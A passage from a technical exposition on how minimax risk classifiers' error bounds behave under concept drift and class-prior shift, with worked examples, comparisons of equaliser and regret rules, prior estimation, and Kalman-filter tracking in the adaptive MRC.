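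The difference can be much larger with many features. For two-class data sets, the 2022 experiments used 800 components (a cosine and a sine for each of 200 random frequencies, in each class). Suppose every weight is 0.01, one gap exceeds its margin by 0.02, and every other gap equals its margin. The 2022 formula then adds 0.02 × 800 × 0.01, or 16 percentage points, while the component form adds 0.02 × 0.01, or 0.02 of a percentage point.

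The component form also doesn't depend on the units of measurement. Recording a price in cents instead of dollars multiplies its gap and margin by 100 and divides its weight by 100, so the weight multiplied by either one stays the same. In the 2022 formula, switching to cents can make the price the worst component, and its gap then multiplies every other feature's weight.

The sharper bound is 1 − τ̂ᵀμ + φ(μ) + |τ − τ̂|ᵀ|μ|. The margins cancel out, so λ affects the bound only through the weights. Mazuelas and colleagues showed that, for a given τ̂, this bound is smallest when λ equals the actual gap, |τ − τ̂|. A somewhat inaccurate λ often raises the bound only a little. In the two-point example with averages of ±0.4, every margin below 0.3 gives the same weights and therefore the same corrected bound of 30%.

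### Comparison with the smallest minimax risk

The bound with β compares the rule with the one that exact knowledge of the current averages would produce. Training chose μ to minimise its objective, so R(U) is at most the value of that objective at μ∞:

R(U) ≤ R∞ + (τ − τ̂)ᵀμ∞ + λᵀ|μ∞|.

Substituting this into the signed inequality gives

R(h) ≤ R∞ + (τ − τ̂)ᵀ(μ∞ − μ) + λᵀ(|μ∞| − |μ|).

The general formula for β comes from taking the largest gap and the largest margin and applying the inequality |μ∞| − |μ| ≤ |μ∞ − μ|. If drift leaves the best weights unchanged, β is zero no matter how large the gap is.

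The 2022 paper states the two results as a chain, R(h) ≤ R(U) + α ≤ R∞ + β. The proof derives both bounds on R(h) from the signed inequality, but it doesn't establish the second inequality in the chain, which can fail with the general formulas. The table gives the bounds for several changes to the two-point example. In every row, τ̂ is (0.3, −0.3) and the rule predicts class 1 when x = +1.

| Current class averages of x | λ | R(U) | R(U) + α, by component | R(U) + α, 2022 formula | R∞ + β | True error |
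|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.6 and −0.6 (no drift) | 0.05 | 25% | 20% | 30% | 20% | 20% |
| +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.05 | 25% | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| +0.4 and −0.4 | 0.15 | 35% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| +0.2 and −0.6 | 0.05 | 25% | 30% | 40% | 30% | 30% |
| +0.8 and −0.8 | 0.05 | 25% | 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| −0.4 and +0.4 | 0.05 | 25% | 70% | 70% | 140% | 70% |

With averages of ±0.4 and λ = 0.15, the 2022 formula gives R(U) + α = 40% and R∞ + β = 30%. The margin is wider than the gap, but the formula takes the absolute value of the difference, so it treats the excess margin as a shortfall. The chain of inequalities holds again if α is set to zero, as the theorem allows in this case, because the error is 30%, R(U) is 35%, and the matching R∞ + β is 60%.

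The component form can also break the chain. When the classes move apart to averages of ±0.8, the error falls to 10%. The correction still adds 5 percentage points because it uses absolute values, so every gap counts as harmful. R∞ falls to 10% and β is zero, so R∞ + β equals the error exactly.

The last row shows the opposite problem. The classes have swapped, and the old rule is wrong 70% of the time. R(U) + α equals that error rate exactly, but R∞ + β is 140%, which is uninformative because an error rate can't exceed 100%. Either bound can be the more useful one, so it is safer to treat them as separate results.

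Drift can also invalidate the lower bound on the error. With λ = 0.05, the reported interval in the two-point example is 15% to 25%. When the averages move to ±0.8, the true error is 10%, below this interval. Mazuelas and colleagues proved a matching correction for the lower bound, which here lowers it by 5 percentage points to exactly 10%.

### A correction nobody can compute

A user can calculate R(U) during training, but not α, because α depends on the current τ. Anyone who knew τ would use it in place of τ̂ and would need no correction. The same is true of R∞ and β.

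For a fixed distribution there is a way round this. Mazuelas and colleagues replace the unknown gap with a wide margin λ_δ that covers it with probability at least 1 − δ:

R(h) ≤ R(U) + (λ_δ − λ)ᵀ|μ|.

A user can then train with small margins, which often give a more accurate rule, and widen the bound afterwards. Mazuelas and colleagues tested this on census records and pulsar signals. In each case, they trained on 1,000 cases from a larger data set and treated the averages over the whole set as τ. Rules trained with the usual small margins had about the same error as rules whose margins matched the actual gaps, and the widened bounds were still informative.

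This repair can fail under drift because a standard λ_δ covers only sampling error. Suppose the old data in the two-point example give exactly τ̂ = (0.3, −0.3). With δ = 0.05, the widened bound is 29.4% after 1,000 old cases, 23.0% after 10,000 and 20.9% after 100,000. Once the averages have shrunk to ±0.4, the true error is 30%, so all three bounds are false, and the one based on the most data is the furthest off.

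Álvarez and colleagues note that R(U) is still an approximate bound if the uncovered part of the gap is not substantial, and they set α to zero in the bounds they plot for their experiments. But a user can't tell from the training data alone whether the uncovered part is substantial. Álvarez and colleagues criticised earlier theories of drift for using quantities that a user cannot compute while learning, and the same criticism applies to α. Their method has an advantage over those theories only when the user has good reason to believe that λ covers the gap, which depends on how τ̂ and λ follow the moving distribution.

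The formula is still useful for working out how much drift a classifier can tolerate. In the two-point example, the sharper bound is 20% plus the average of the two gaps. If an error of 35% is acceptable, the average gap can be as large as 0.15. With equally common classes, the class averages of x can then be off by up to 0.3 on average. Someone who knows the application may be able to judge whether a shift that large is plausible, even though nobody can estimate the shift from the old data.

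### What drift does to the deterministic rule

These bounds apply to the randomised rule. The deterministic version errs only where the randomised rule gives the true label a probability of ½ or less, so its error probability is at most twice that of the randomised rule, as in the fixed-distribution case. After drift, its error probability is therefore at most 2(R(U) + α).

The deterministic rule's error can be almost twice the randomised rule's. If the randomised rule gives class 1 a probability of 51% in every case and the true class is always 2, its error is 51%, while the deterministic rule's error is 100% because it always picks class 1.

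The difference matters under drift, even when drift creates no estimation gap. In the earlier four-valued variation, class 1 always had x = 1, class 2 always had x = −1, and the reported bound was 33%. Suppose class 1 changes to x = 3 or x = −1, equally often, and class 2 changes to x = −3 or x = 1, also equally often. The class averages are still +1 and −1, so τ is unchanged and α is zero.

The randomised rule has an error of 33% both before and after the change. It always predicts class 1 at x = 3 but predicts it with probability 1/3 at x = −1, so its average loss is ½ × 2/3 = 1/3. The deterministic rule's error rises from 0% to 50%. The 33% bound never applied to this rule, whose error was only guaranteed to be at most 67%, even though it did better on the old data.

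The second convex problem, which bounds the deterministic rule directly, gives a tighter bound of 50% here. The argument for α also applies to this bound, with the weights from the second problem replacing μ. Without that extra calculation, only the doubled guarantee is available, and in a two-class problem it is useful only if R(U) + α is below 25%, because a coin toss has an error of 50%.

### Cases unlike any in the record

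The theorem also requires the correct value of φ(μ), but in practice the maximum is taken only over cases that have already appeared. The algorithm of Álvarez and colleagues keeps a list of pairs, each made up of a case and a set of labels. It adds the pairs for the latest case before each update and carries forward only the most recent pairs that determined the maximum (100 in the experiments).

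This shortcut can make the bound fail even when α is zero. In the same four-valued example, if the old record contains only x = 1 and x = −1, the algorithm does not limit the scores at x = 3. It chooses weights of (½, −½) and reports a bound of zero. After the change just described, its error is 50%, although τ is the same as before. If the list had included x = 3, φ(μ) for those weights would have been ½ instead of −½, and the bound would have been 100%.

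The reported bound rises once cases with more extreme scores arrive, because each new case enters the list before the next update. Until then, the bound depends on new cases not having more extreme scores than the old ones, an assumption unrelated to averages.

### Counting mistakes over time

A single error probability is hard to check, because each case produces only a right or a wrong answer. The theorem also bounds the total number of mistakes over many cases, which is easy to count.

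Let M_t be 1 if the prediction at time t is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let V_t = M_t − R(h_t). The rule h_t depends only on cases before time t. If the new case comes from the current distribution independently of the earlier ones, the expected value of M_t given the past is R(h_t), so the expected value of V_t is zero. Terms with this property are called martingale differences. Each V_t is also between −1 and 1. For such terms, Azuma's inequality states that

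P(V_1 + … + V_T ≥ ε) ≤ exp(−ε² / 2T).

Setting the right side equal to δ gives ε = √(2T log(1/δ)). With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of mistakes is therefore at most

R(h_1) + … + R(h_T) + √(2T log(1/δ)).

Replacing each R(h_t) with R(U_t) + α_t gives the general form of the total-mistakes bound. When every α_t is zero, the bound reduces to the sum of the reported bounds plus the square-root term.

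A sharper version of Azuma's inequality halves the square-root term, because V_t, given the past, can take only the values −R(h_t) and 1 − R(h_t), which are exactly 1 apart. For the 45,312 half-hours of the electricity record with δ = 0.05, the term falls from 521 mistakes to about 261. Both versions apply only when the number of cases T is fixed in advance. Someone who checks the count after every case and stops when it looks worst needs a larger allowance.

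A more serious limitation is that, although the distribution may change at every step, the next case must not depend on the previous ones in any way that R(h_t) leaves out. Electricity prices violate this assumption. In that record, 85% of labels match the previous one and 42% are UP, so the chance of UP is about 82% after an UP half-hour and about 13% after a DOWN one. If R(h_t) is computed under a slowly changing distribution with about 42% UP, the expected value of V_t given the past is generally not zero, so Azuma's inequality doesn't apply.

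If we define the current distribution as the one that holds given everything seen so far, Azuma's inequality applies again. But τ then jumps whenever the label changes, and either λ must cover those jumps or α becomes large. Ignoring the dependence between cases can make the allowance much too small. For example, if cases came in runs of ten identical copies and the rule stayed the same within each run, the chance variation would be √10 times as large, and the allowance for the electricity record would have to grow from 521 mistakes to about 1,650.

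A total can hide a bound that is false at every step, as well as a brief rise in the error. Suppose the two-point classifier reports a bound of 25% throughout 1,000 cases, but its error is 30%. The expected number of mistakes is then 300. With δ = 0.05, the limit is 250 + 77 = 327, so the count will usually stay below it. With the halved allowance, the limit is 289, and the count will usually exceed it. After 10,000 cases, even the original version detects the problem, with about 3,000 mistakes against a limit of 2,745.

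## How errors in the class priors change the bound

Drift can also change the class priors, as when spam arrives in waves or a disease spreads or recedes. A wrong prior causes an error in the mean vector τ, as a wrong class average does, but its effect on the classifier's error rate is more limited because the priors must add up to 1.

### Prior errors and class-average errors

Write γ for a feature's average within a class, so that a component of τ is πγ. With π̂ and γ̂ for the estimates, the gap in that component splits into two parts:

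πγ − π̂γ̂ = (π − π̂)γ + π̂(γ − γ̂),

and therefore

|πγ − π̂γ̂| ≤ |π − π̂||γ| + π̂|γ − γ̂|.

The effect of an error in a class prior is proportional to the size of the class average, and the effect of an error in the average is proportional to the estimated prior. If a class with an estimated prior of 1% grows to 10% of cases and its average is 0.8, the prior error alone creates a gap of (0.10 − 0.01) × 0.8 = 0.072.

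The two errors can also cancel. If a class shrinks from 50% to 40% of cases while its average rises from 0.8 to 1.0, the product is 0.4 before and after, so the gap is zero, although the right side of the inequality is 0.2. Margins that add separate allowances for the prior and the average can therefore be wider than necessary.

### The error of a fixed rule is linear in the priors

In a variant of the two-point example, the class averages of x are 0.8 and −0.4, so x is +1 in 90% of class 1 and in 30% of class 2. The classes are equally common, so τ = (0.4, −0.2). With exact estimates and λ = 0, the best weights are still (½, −½), the rule still predicts class 1 when x = +1, and the reported bound of 20% equals the true error.

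This rule misclassifies 10% of class 1 and 30% of class 2. Changing only the priors does not change those rates. When the priors move from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.3, 0.7), the error rises from 20% to 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 30% = 24%.

In general, write E_y for the error rate of a fixed rule within class y. Then

R(h) = Σ π_y E_y,

which is linear in the priors. Gilet, Barbosa and Fillatre (2021), in *Box-Constrained Optimization for Minimax Supervised Learning*, start from this formula and note that the error can climb as high as the largest class error rate. That happens when every case comes from the class the rule handles worst.

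Anyone who calculates the error with estimated priors π̂ gets it wrong by Σ (π_y − π̂_y) E_y. The prior errors add up to zero, so subtracting the same number from every E_y changes nothing. Subtracting the midpoint between the largest and smallest E_y leaves no term larger than half the spread between them, which gives

|misstatement| ≤ ½ Σ |π_y − π̂_y| × (largest E_y − smallest E_y).

In the example, half the summed prior error is 0.2 and the spread is 0.2, so the misstatement is at most 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, or 4 percentage points. With two classes, the misstatement always equals the product of these two quantities.

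This limit is easier to use than the correction α because the class error rates can come from old labelled data, as long as the class-conditional distributions have not changed. The user has to guess only how much the class priors have changed. Someone confident that class 1 makes up between 30% and 70% of cases can conclude that the error is between 16% and 24%.

A rule chosen with a wrong prior can still be the best one available. In the example, this holds as long as class 1 makes up between 25% and 87.5% of cases. If class 1 makes up 30%, the rule's error is 24%, and no rule does better. At 20%, its error rises to 26%, while always predicting class 2 would give an error of 20%.

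*Quantization of Prior Probabilities for Hypothesis Testing* (2008) shows that when a rule uses a noisy measurement, designing it for the wrong prior always increases the risk, because any change in the prior shifts the best decision threshold. When x has only two values, by contrast, the best rule stays the same until the prior changes a lot.

### How absolute values lose the cancellation

The general bounds treat this prior change much more harshly. The new mean vector is (0.24, −0.28), so the gaps are 0.16 and 0.08.

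| Method | Correction | Upper bound on the error |
|---|---|---|
| Signed errors | 0.16 × ½ − 0.08 × ½ = 0.04 | 24% |
| Component by component | 0.16 × ½ + 0.08 × ½ = 0.12 | 32% |
| Largest component | 0.16 × 1 = 0.16 | 36% |

Class 1 has become rarer and class 2 more common, so the classifier gets fewer correct answers from class 1 and more from class 2. The signed calculation subtracts this gain from the loss and gives the true error, whereas taking absolute values adds the gain as if it were a second loss.

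An error of 32% would require a mean vector of (0.24, −0.12). With class averages of 0.8 and −0.4, both priors would have to be 0.3, but priors must add up to 1. Only distributions in which the classes have also moved closer together can produce a 32% error. The uncertainty set contains such distributions because it limits only the products of priors and averages.

The component-by-component bound can rise even when the error does not change. With the original averages of +0.6 and −0.6, the rule misclassifies 20% of each class, so its error is 20% whatever the priors are. The same move in the priors to (0.3, 0.7) still creates gaps of 0.12, which raise the bound to 32%.

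When there is good reason to believe only the priors change, a better uncertainty set keeps the class-conditional distributions fixed and limits the priors directly. For averages of 0.8 and −0.4 and a class 1 share between 30% and 70%, the worst-case error over that set is 24%.

### Rules built for unknown priors

The classical statistical answer to a completely unknown prior is the equaliser rule, which has the same error rate in every class, so its overall error does not depend on the priors. In the example, it predicts class 2 when x = −1, and when x = +1 it predicts class 1 with probability 5/6. It misclassifies 25% of each class. The original rule's error can reach 30%, so the equaliser lowers the worst case by 5 percentage points. If the priors stay at one half each, however, the equaliser's error is 25%, compared with 20% for the original rule.

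The equaliser is also the best rule for the least favourable prior, which is the prior at which the lowest achievable error is highest. Here that prior is a class 1 share of 25%. The usual way to compute a minimax rule of this kind is to find the least favourable prior. For example, *Deep Minimax Classifiers for Imbalanced Datasets* (2025) describes a method for neural networks that alternates between training on a target prior and shifting that target towards the least favourable one.

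Protecting against every possible prior is often excessive. Gilet and colleagues let an expert set a lower and an upper limit for the share of each class, such as the highest plausible frequency of a disease. Their box-constrained classifier protects only against priors within those limits. It requires discrete features, so that one can estimate from the training data how often each combination of feature values occurs in each class.

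The algorithm starts from the training priors and finds the best rule for them. It then raises the priors of the classes with the highest error rates, moves to the nearest priors within the limits, and repeats with smaller and smaller steps. The lowest possible error is a concave function of the priors, so any local maximum the search finds is also the global maximum. In the two-point example, limits of 30% and 70% lead back to the original rule, so the protection adds no error. If the limits include 25%, the search aims for the equaliser rule, which has the same error rate on both classes.

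Gilet and colleagues tested the method on records from the Framingham heart study. Of 3,658 patients, 15% developed coronary heart disease within ten years. A rule that predicts "no disease" for everybody is wrong for only 15% of them, but it misses every patient who becomes ill. As the researchers widened the limits around the training priors, the error rates of the two classes moved closer together, and the classifier identified more of the patients who would become ill. The overall error at the least favourable prior also rose. A full equaliser has that higher error even if the share of patients who become ill stays at 15%.

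The method has a theoretical flaw: Gilet and colleagues swap the order of the minimum over rules and the maximum over priors while considering only deterministic rules, but the swap is generally valid only if randomised rules are allowed. At the least favourable prior in the two-point example, the original rule and "always class 2" both have an error of 25%. The algorithm returns one of these two rules, whose worst-case errors are 30% and 100% respectively. Only the randomised rule that equalises the error rates of the two classes achieves a worst-case error of 25%.

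In *Softmin Discrete Minimax Classifier for Imbalanced Classes and Prior Probability Shifts*, Gilet, Guyomard and colleagues (2024) compute a randomised rule that is close to an equaliser. It can work alone or on top of a trained neural network or decision tree, and their tests on CIFAR-100 show that it can handle 100 classes. They recommend it when the rare classes matter and the error rates should be equal across classes. Like an equaliser, it cannot take advantage of priors that make the problem easy.

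Another approach minimises the largest possible regret, which is a rule's excess risk over the best rule for the actual prior. Alaiz-Rodríguez, Guerrero-Curieses and Cid-Sueiro (2007) take this approach in *Minimax Regret Classifier for Imprecise Class Distributions*. If all priors are possible and correct answers incur the same loss in every class, as with the 0-1 loss, the result is the ordinary minimax rule. The two rules differ when the priors are restricted or when the loss for a correct answer varies by class.

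The table shows the difference in the two-point example when class 1 can make up between 10% and 50% of cases. The regret rule predicts class 1 with probability 5/8 when x = +1, and class 2 when x = −1.

| Class 1 share | Lowest possible error | Original rule | Equaliser | Regret rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 28% | 25% | 21% |
| 30% | 24% | 24% | 25% | 26% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% | 25% | 31% |

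The largest regret is 18 percentage points for the original rule, 15 for the equaliser and 11 for the regret rule. But the regret rule has the highest error of the three when the priors stay at one half each. It trades accuracy there for better performance when class 1 is rare and a very low error is possible.

Alaiz-Rodríguez and colleagues measured regret in units of cost. In their simulated test, 93% of the training cases belonged to one class. When the priors could take any value, the largest regret was 3.39 for the standard classifier and 0.77 for the regret classifier. If the priors do not change, the expected cost per case, calculated from the simulated distributions, is about 2.58 with the regret classifier and about 2.15 with the standard one. When they limited the majority class to between 55% and 95% of cases, a regret classifier built for that range had a largest regret of 0.24,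 compared with 0.83 for the standard classifier.

The insurance example shows why an alternative to ordinary minimax can be useful. Contacting somebody who does not buy costs 1 unit, and finding a buyer earns 17. The minimax classifier limited its worst expected cost to 0.02, essentially by contacting nobody, but it could fall 16.32 units short of the best rule if buyers were common. The largest such shortfall, or regret, was 2.78 for the standard classifier and 0.92 for the minimax regret classifier.

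Protecting against regret can also increase it if the protection covers implausible priors. On Australian credit records, with both class priors limited to a realistic range, the largest regret was 0.03 for the standard classifier and 0.64 for the regret classifier built for all possible priors. Building the regret classifier for the realistic range reduced its largest regret to 0.03. Across all eight real data sets, the largest regret of the version with limits never exceeded the standard classifier's, so most of the benefit depends on choosing sensible limits.

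### Estimating the priors from recent labels

Instead of guarding against unknown priors, a classifier can estimate them. Jiao, Zhang and Nowak (2011), in *Minimax-Optimal Bounds for Detectors Based on Estimated Prior Probabilities*, worked out how much accuracy this costs in two-class problems where the class-conditional distributions are known exactly. They estimate the prior q of one class by q̂, its share among n labelled cases, and use the rule that would be best if q̂ were correct. On average, the excess error is at most

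√(q(1 − q)/n) ≤ 1/(2√n).

For 200 labels, that is at most 3.5 percentage points.

The proof uses the fact that a rule's error is linear in the class prior. If q̂ were the true prior, the rule built for it would be at least as good as any other. Moving from q̂ to the true prior q changes that rule's error by (q − q̂) times the difference between its class error rates, and this difference cannot exceed 1. The corresponding change for the best rule for q averages to zero because q̂ is right on average. The expected excess error is therefore no larger than the average size of the error in the prior.

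No method can improve on the 1/√n rate for every pair of class-conditional distributions. But the excess usually shrinks faster, typically as 1/n, because a small prior error changes the decision only for cases that were nearly tied. If no cases are nearly tied, which is always true when the features can take only finitely many values, the excess falls exponentially with n. In the two-point example, the rule would change only if the estimated share of class 1 dropped below 25% or rose above 87.5%. With 200 labels from equally common classes, 25% is about seven standard errors below the true share of 50%.

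The reported bound is more sensitive to errors in the estimated prior than the classification rule is. Any such error changes τ̂ and therefore R(U), even if no prediction changes.

The adaptive MRC (AMRC) of Álvarez and colleagues estimates each class prior as that class's share of the last 200 labels, and tracks the class averages with a separate filter. For two equally common classes, the standard error of this share is √(0.25/200), or about 0.035. In the two-point example with averages of 0.8 and −0.4, if the prior is off by that amount, the estimate of the rule's error is off by 0.7 percentage points. The component-by-component correction is 2.1 points, because it again adds the sizes of two effects that partly cancel.

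The estimated prior of a rare class has a smaller standard error than that of a common class, but the error is larger relative to the prior. For a class that makes up 1% of cases, a window of 200 labels contains two from that class on average and none about 13% of the time. When there are none, the estimated prior is zero, and so is every component of τ̂ for that class.

The window's estimate also lags behind the true prior, because its labels are about 100 steps old on average. If a prior rises steadily, the estimate equals the prior's value about 100 steps earlier, so a prior that rises by 0.2 over 1,000 steps stays about 0.02 above its estimate. If a prior suddenly jumps by 0.2, the estimate is still off by 0.1 after 100 steps and catches up after 200, apart from sampling error.

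A longer window reduces the sampling error but increases the lag. For equally common classes whose prior moves by r per step, a window of W labels has a mean squared error of roughly

1/(4W) + (rW/2)².

The best window length is W = (2r²)^(−1/3), where r is the change in the prior per step. If the prior moves by about 0.25 per 1,000 steps, the best window is 200, which gives a lag of 0.025 and a standard error of 0.035. If the prior moves eight times more slowly, the best window is four times as long, so a fixed window is ideal for only one speed of drift.

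These calculations assume independent labels, but the labels in the electricity record are not independent. If each label there depended only on the one before it, the share of UP in a window of 200 half-hours (just over four days) would have a standard error of about 0.08 instead of 0.035, as if the window held fewer than 40 independent labels. A low share of UP in one window may therefore come from a few long runs rather than a lasting change in the prior.

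### Estimating the priors without labels

Late labels increase the lag. If each label arrives 500 cases after its features, a 200-label window estimates the priors as they were about 600 cases ago. The features are available immediately, and they contain information about the current priors if the class-conditional distributions have not changed.

In the two-point example with averages of 0.8 and −0.4, the overall share of cases with x = +1 is

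0.9π₁ + 0.3(1 − π₁) = 0.3 + 0.6π₁.

If x is +1 in 48% of new cases, class 1 must make up (0.48 − 0.3)/0.6 = 30% of them.

Dividing by 0.6 also magnifies the sampling error. The estimated prior has a standard error of 0.059 from 200 unlabelled cases, compared with 0.032 from 200 labelled ones, so reaching the same accuracy takes more than three times as many unlabelled cases. If x were +1 in 60% of class 1 and 50% of class 2, the divisor would be 0.1 and the standard error about 0.35, too large for the estimate to be useful. Jiao and colleagues proved that when the class-conditional distributions are known and overlap only partly, unlabelled data achieve the same rate of improvement as labelled data, but with a constant that gets worse as the overlap grows.

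Real classifiers have too many features for this direct calculation. A common alternative is expectation-maximisation (EM), which starts from the probabilities that a trained classifier gives for each case. In the two-point example, an accurate classifier trained with equally common classes gives class 1 a probability of 75% when x = +1 and 12.5% when x = −1. These probabilities average 42.5% over the new cases. EM takes that average as its next estimate of the prior, uses it to adjust the probabilities for each case, and averages again. The second estimate is 38%, and further rounds bring it down to 30%.

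*Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (Hu and Barria, 2025) extends EM to problems with many unevenly represented classes. Its method, FMAPLS, steadies the estimate with a probability distribution over the possible priors, which it adjusts as data come in. An online version updates the estimate after each case, using computation proportional to the number of classes. In this version, a setting that produces smaller updates makes the estimate more accurate but slower to adapt, a trade-off like the one for window length.

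Hu and Barria tested these methods on CIFAR-100 with different class proportions in training and testing. They measured the error in the estimated priors by KL divergence, which is zero for a perfect estimate. The table shows results for a fairly mild training imbalance, where the most common class had about five times as many examples as the rarest. The test imbalance was about fifty to one, with the classes in a different order of frequency.

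| Method | KL divergence | Accuracy after correction |
|---|---|---|
| EM | 0.109 | 68.5% |
| BBSE (uses the classifier's known pattern of confusions) | 0.069 | 68.3% |
| RLLS (a regularised version of BBSE) | 0.606 | 63.0% |
| FMAPLS | 0.053 | 68.3% |
| Online FMAPLS | 0.082 | 68.1% |

FMAPLS estimated the priors with half the divergence of plain EM, but accuracy did not improve. RLLS produced a much worse estimate, which lowered accuracy by more than 5 percentage points. When the training data were also imbalanced by about fifty to one, divergence was 2.26 for BBSE and 0.34 for EM, and accuracy was 45.1% and 52.9% respectively. This fits the theory of Jiao and colleagues, in which small errors in the priors change few decisions. Better estimates could still affect an MRC's reported bound, but these experiments measured only the priors and the accuracy.

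### When the classes have changed as well

All these estimates from unlabelled data assume that the class-conditional distributions are the same as in training. If those distributions have changed, the estimation methods wrongly treat that change as a change in the priors.

The size of the mistake is easy to calculate for two classes and a yes-or-no feature. Let a and b be the current shares of class 1 and class 2 with x = +1, and let â and b̂ be the old shares, with â larger than b̂. Given unlimited unlabelled data, the estimated prior is wrong by

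π̂₁ − π₁ = ( π₁(a − â) + (1 − π₁)(b − b̂) ) / (â − b̂).

If neither class-conditional share has moved by more than ε, the prior error is at most ε/(â − b̂). In the two-point example, a change of 0.1 in the shares can shift the estimated prior by up to 0.17. More unlabelled data cannot reduce this error.

Suppose the priors stay at one half each, but the average of class 1 falls from 0.8 to 0.4, so that x is +1 in 70% of class 1. Half of all cases now have x = +1, and the formula for the prior gives a class 1 share of 33%. With that prior and the old class averages, the MRC's bound is 23%, but the true error is 30%.

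The mistake can also make the rule worse. If the average of class 1 falls to 0.1, the estimated share of class 1 drops to 21%, below the 25% at which "always class 2" becomes the best rule under the old class-conditional distributions. The predicted error after switching to that rule is 21%, but the actual error is 50%. The original rule is still the best one and would have given an error of 37.5%.

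Richer features sometimes reveal that the class-conditional distributions have changed, because no mixture of the old ones reproduces the new feature distribution. In the two-point example, this check misses the change whenever the share of x = +1 is between 30% and 90%, because every such share matches some prior. Labels are a more direct check. In the last example, about 25 of 50 fresh labels would belong to class 1, compared with about 10 under the estimated prior.

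## Estimating a moving distribution and how sure to be of the estimate

Under drift, the reported bound is reliable only if the confidence vector λ covers the error in the estimated mean vector τ̂. Recent cases are more relevant than old ones but fewer, so any estimate has to balance relevance against sample size. The adaptive MRC (AMRC) does this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking moving objects from noisy measurements.

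### How a Kalman filter works

Suppose an unknown quantity moves a little between measurements, and each measurement contains some random noise. The filter stores its current estimate and P, the expected squared error of that estimate. Before each measurement it allows for movement. If the change has mean zero and variance q, the estimate stays where it is and P grows by q. When a measurement z with noise variance r arrives, the filter moves part of the way towards it:

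new estimate = old estimate + K (z − old estimate), with K = P / (P + r),

new P = (1 − K) P.

The fraction K is called the gain. It is close to 1 when the old estimate is much less certain than the measurement and close to 0 when the old estimate is much more certain.

In the two-point example, suppose the unknown quantity is the average of x in class 1, which is 0.6. A single case from that class is a very noisy measurement, because x is either +1 or −1 and has a variance of 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. If P is 0.02, the gain is 0.02/(0.02 + 0.64), or 3%. A case with x = −1 is 1.6 below the estimate and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.55, while a case with x = +1 raises it to 0.61. Either way, P falls to 0.0194. Adding q = 0.0006 to allow for movement brings P back to 0.02 before the next case, so the filter has settled.

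If the changes and the noise have mean zero, are uncorrelated and have known variances, no other unbiased linear estimate has a smaller expected squared error. But P depends only on q and r, not on the measured values, so a run of surprising measurements moves the estimate without increasing its reported uncertainty.

### One filter for each class and feature

In 2022, Álvarez and colleagues gave the AMRC a separate filter for each feature in each class. Each filter tracks the feature's average within that class. Multiplying this average by the class prior, estimated from the last 200 labels, gives one component of τ̂. A two-class problem with 400 features therefore needs 800 filters.

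A new labelled case updates only the filters of its own class. The other filters only allow for movement, so their P grows by q at every step. For a class that makes up 1% of cases, a typical wait of 100 steps would raise P from 0.02 to 0.08 in the example above. The published software, *Source code for MRCpy.amrc* (Alvarez, 2022), doesn't follow the equations here. It adds q only once after each case of a class, however long the wait for the next one, so the stated uncertainty about a rare class can be far too small.

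The simplest filter has order 0 and assumes that an average stays put apart from random changes. An order 1 filter also estimates the average's velocity, and an order 2 filter its acceleration as well. The prediction for a time Δ later is the start of a Taylor series:

position + Δ × velocity + ½Δ² × acceleration.

The velocity likewise changes by Δ times the acceleration, and random noise represents the omitted terms. The gain becomes a list of numbers, one each for position, velocity and acceleration, so each prediction error corrects all three. MRCpy, the software library that includes the AMRC, uses order 1 by default.

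Velocity helps when an average moves steadily. If the class 1 average falls by 0.002 per measurement, an order 0 filter with a gain of 3% trails behind it by 0.002/0.03, or about 0.07. An order 1 filter learns the velocity and closes the gap. The same extrapolation can go badly wrong for a class that stops appearing. Starting from 0.6, the equations would predict an average of −1 after 800 steps without a case, and impossible values after that. (The library avoids this by accident, because it extrapolates by only one step.)

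Higher orders also have more unknowns to estimate. In the 2022 experiments, they could reduce total mistakes but did worse at the start. In 2025, Álvarez and colleagues found that order 2 could do worse than order 1 for the same reason.

### Learning from batches

*Minimax Forward and Backward Learning of Evolving Tasks with Performance Guarantees* (Álvarez, Mazuelas and Lozano, 2023) adapts the filter to data that arrive in batches, such as school portraits grouped by year. The measurement is now the average of Φ over a batch of n cases, and the filter tracks each component of τ directly, without a separate estimate of the class prior.

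For one component, let σ² be the variance of the feature, d the expected squared change in its average from one batch to the next, and s_j the expected squared error after batch j. The forward recursion is

η_j = (s_{j−1} + d) / (σ²/n + s_{j−1} + d),

τ̂_j = τ̂_{j−1} + η_j (average of batch j − τ̂_{j−1}),

s_j = η_j σ²/n.

This is the order 0 filter again, with η_j as the gain. It is easier to interpret in terms of the effective sample size N_j = σ²/s_j, the number of current cases whose plain average would be equally accurate:

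N_j = n + N_{j−1} / (1 + N_{j−1} d/σ²).

The recursion gives the new batch full weight and discounts all older ones. In one example, a feature has variance 1, each batch has 100 cases and d = 0.0001, so the feature's average typically moves by 0.01 between batches.

| Batches so far | Gain | Effective sample size |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100 |
| 2 | 50% | 199 |
| 5 | 21% | 472 |
| 10 | 13% | 791 |
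| 20 | 9.9% | 1,011 |
| Very many | 9.5% | 1,051 |

The limit is the positive solution of N² − 100N − 1,000,000 = 0, which is about 1,051. A classifier that has to work on the next batch before any of its labels arrive must allow for one more change in the distribution, which reduces N to about 951. The standard error of its estimate is then 0.032, compared with 0.1 from a single batch.

Each component can have its own gain, which matters because components drift at different speeds. The 2025 paper plots three components of the mean vector for Airlines, a record of flight delays. One often rises while others fall, and another changes much more slowly than its neighbour. In our example, a second, faster component with d = 0.01 would have an ideal gain of 62%, which gives 162 effective samples. If both components had to use the average of their two gains, 36%, the slow one would drop from 1,051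 effective samples to 446 and the fast one from 162 to 108.

### Estimating the speed of drift

The recursion needs a value for d, which nobody knows in advance. The batch papers estimate d from the squared differences between the averages of neighbouring batches, and their experiments use the mean of just two such differences.

These differences include sampling noise as well as drift. In the example, each batch average has a sampling variance of 0.01, so the expected squared difference between neighbouring averages is 0.0001 + 0.02 = 0.0201, about 200 times the true d. A filter that used this value for d would have a gain of 73% and calculate that its estimate was worth 136 samples. The estimate would be worth 173, because the true drift is slower than this value implies, but the correct d would have given an estimate worth 1,051.

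Subtracting the known sampling noise would correct the average, but two differences are far too few to detect a squared drift of 0.0001 under noise of 0.02. Comparing batches further apart would help, because drift accumulates and sampling noise does not. Over 100 batches, the expected squared drift reaches 0.01, half the noise.

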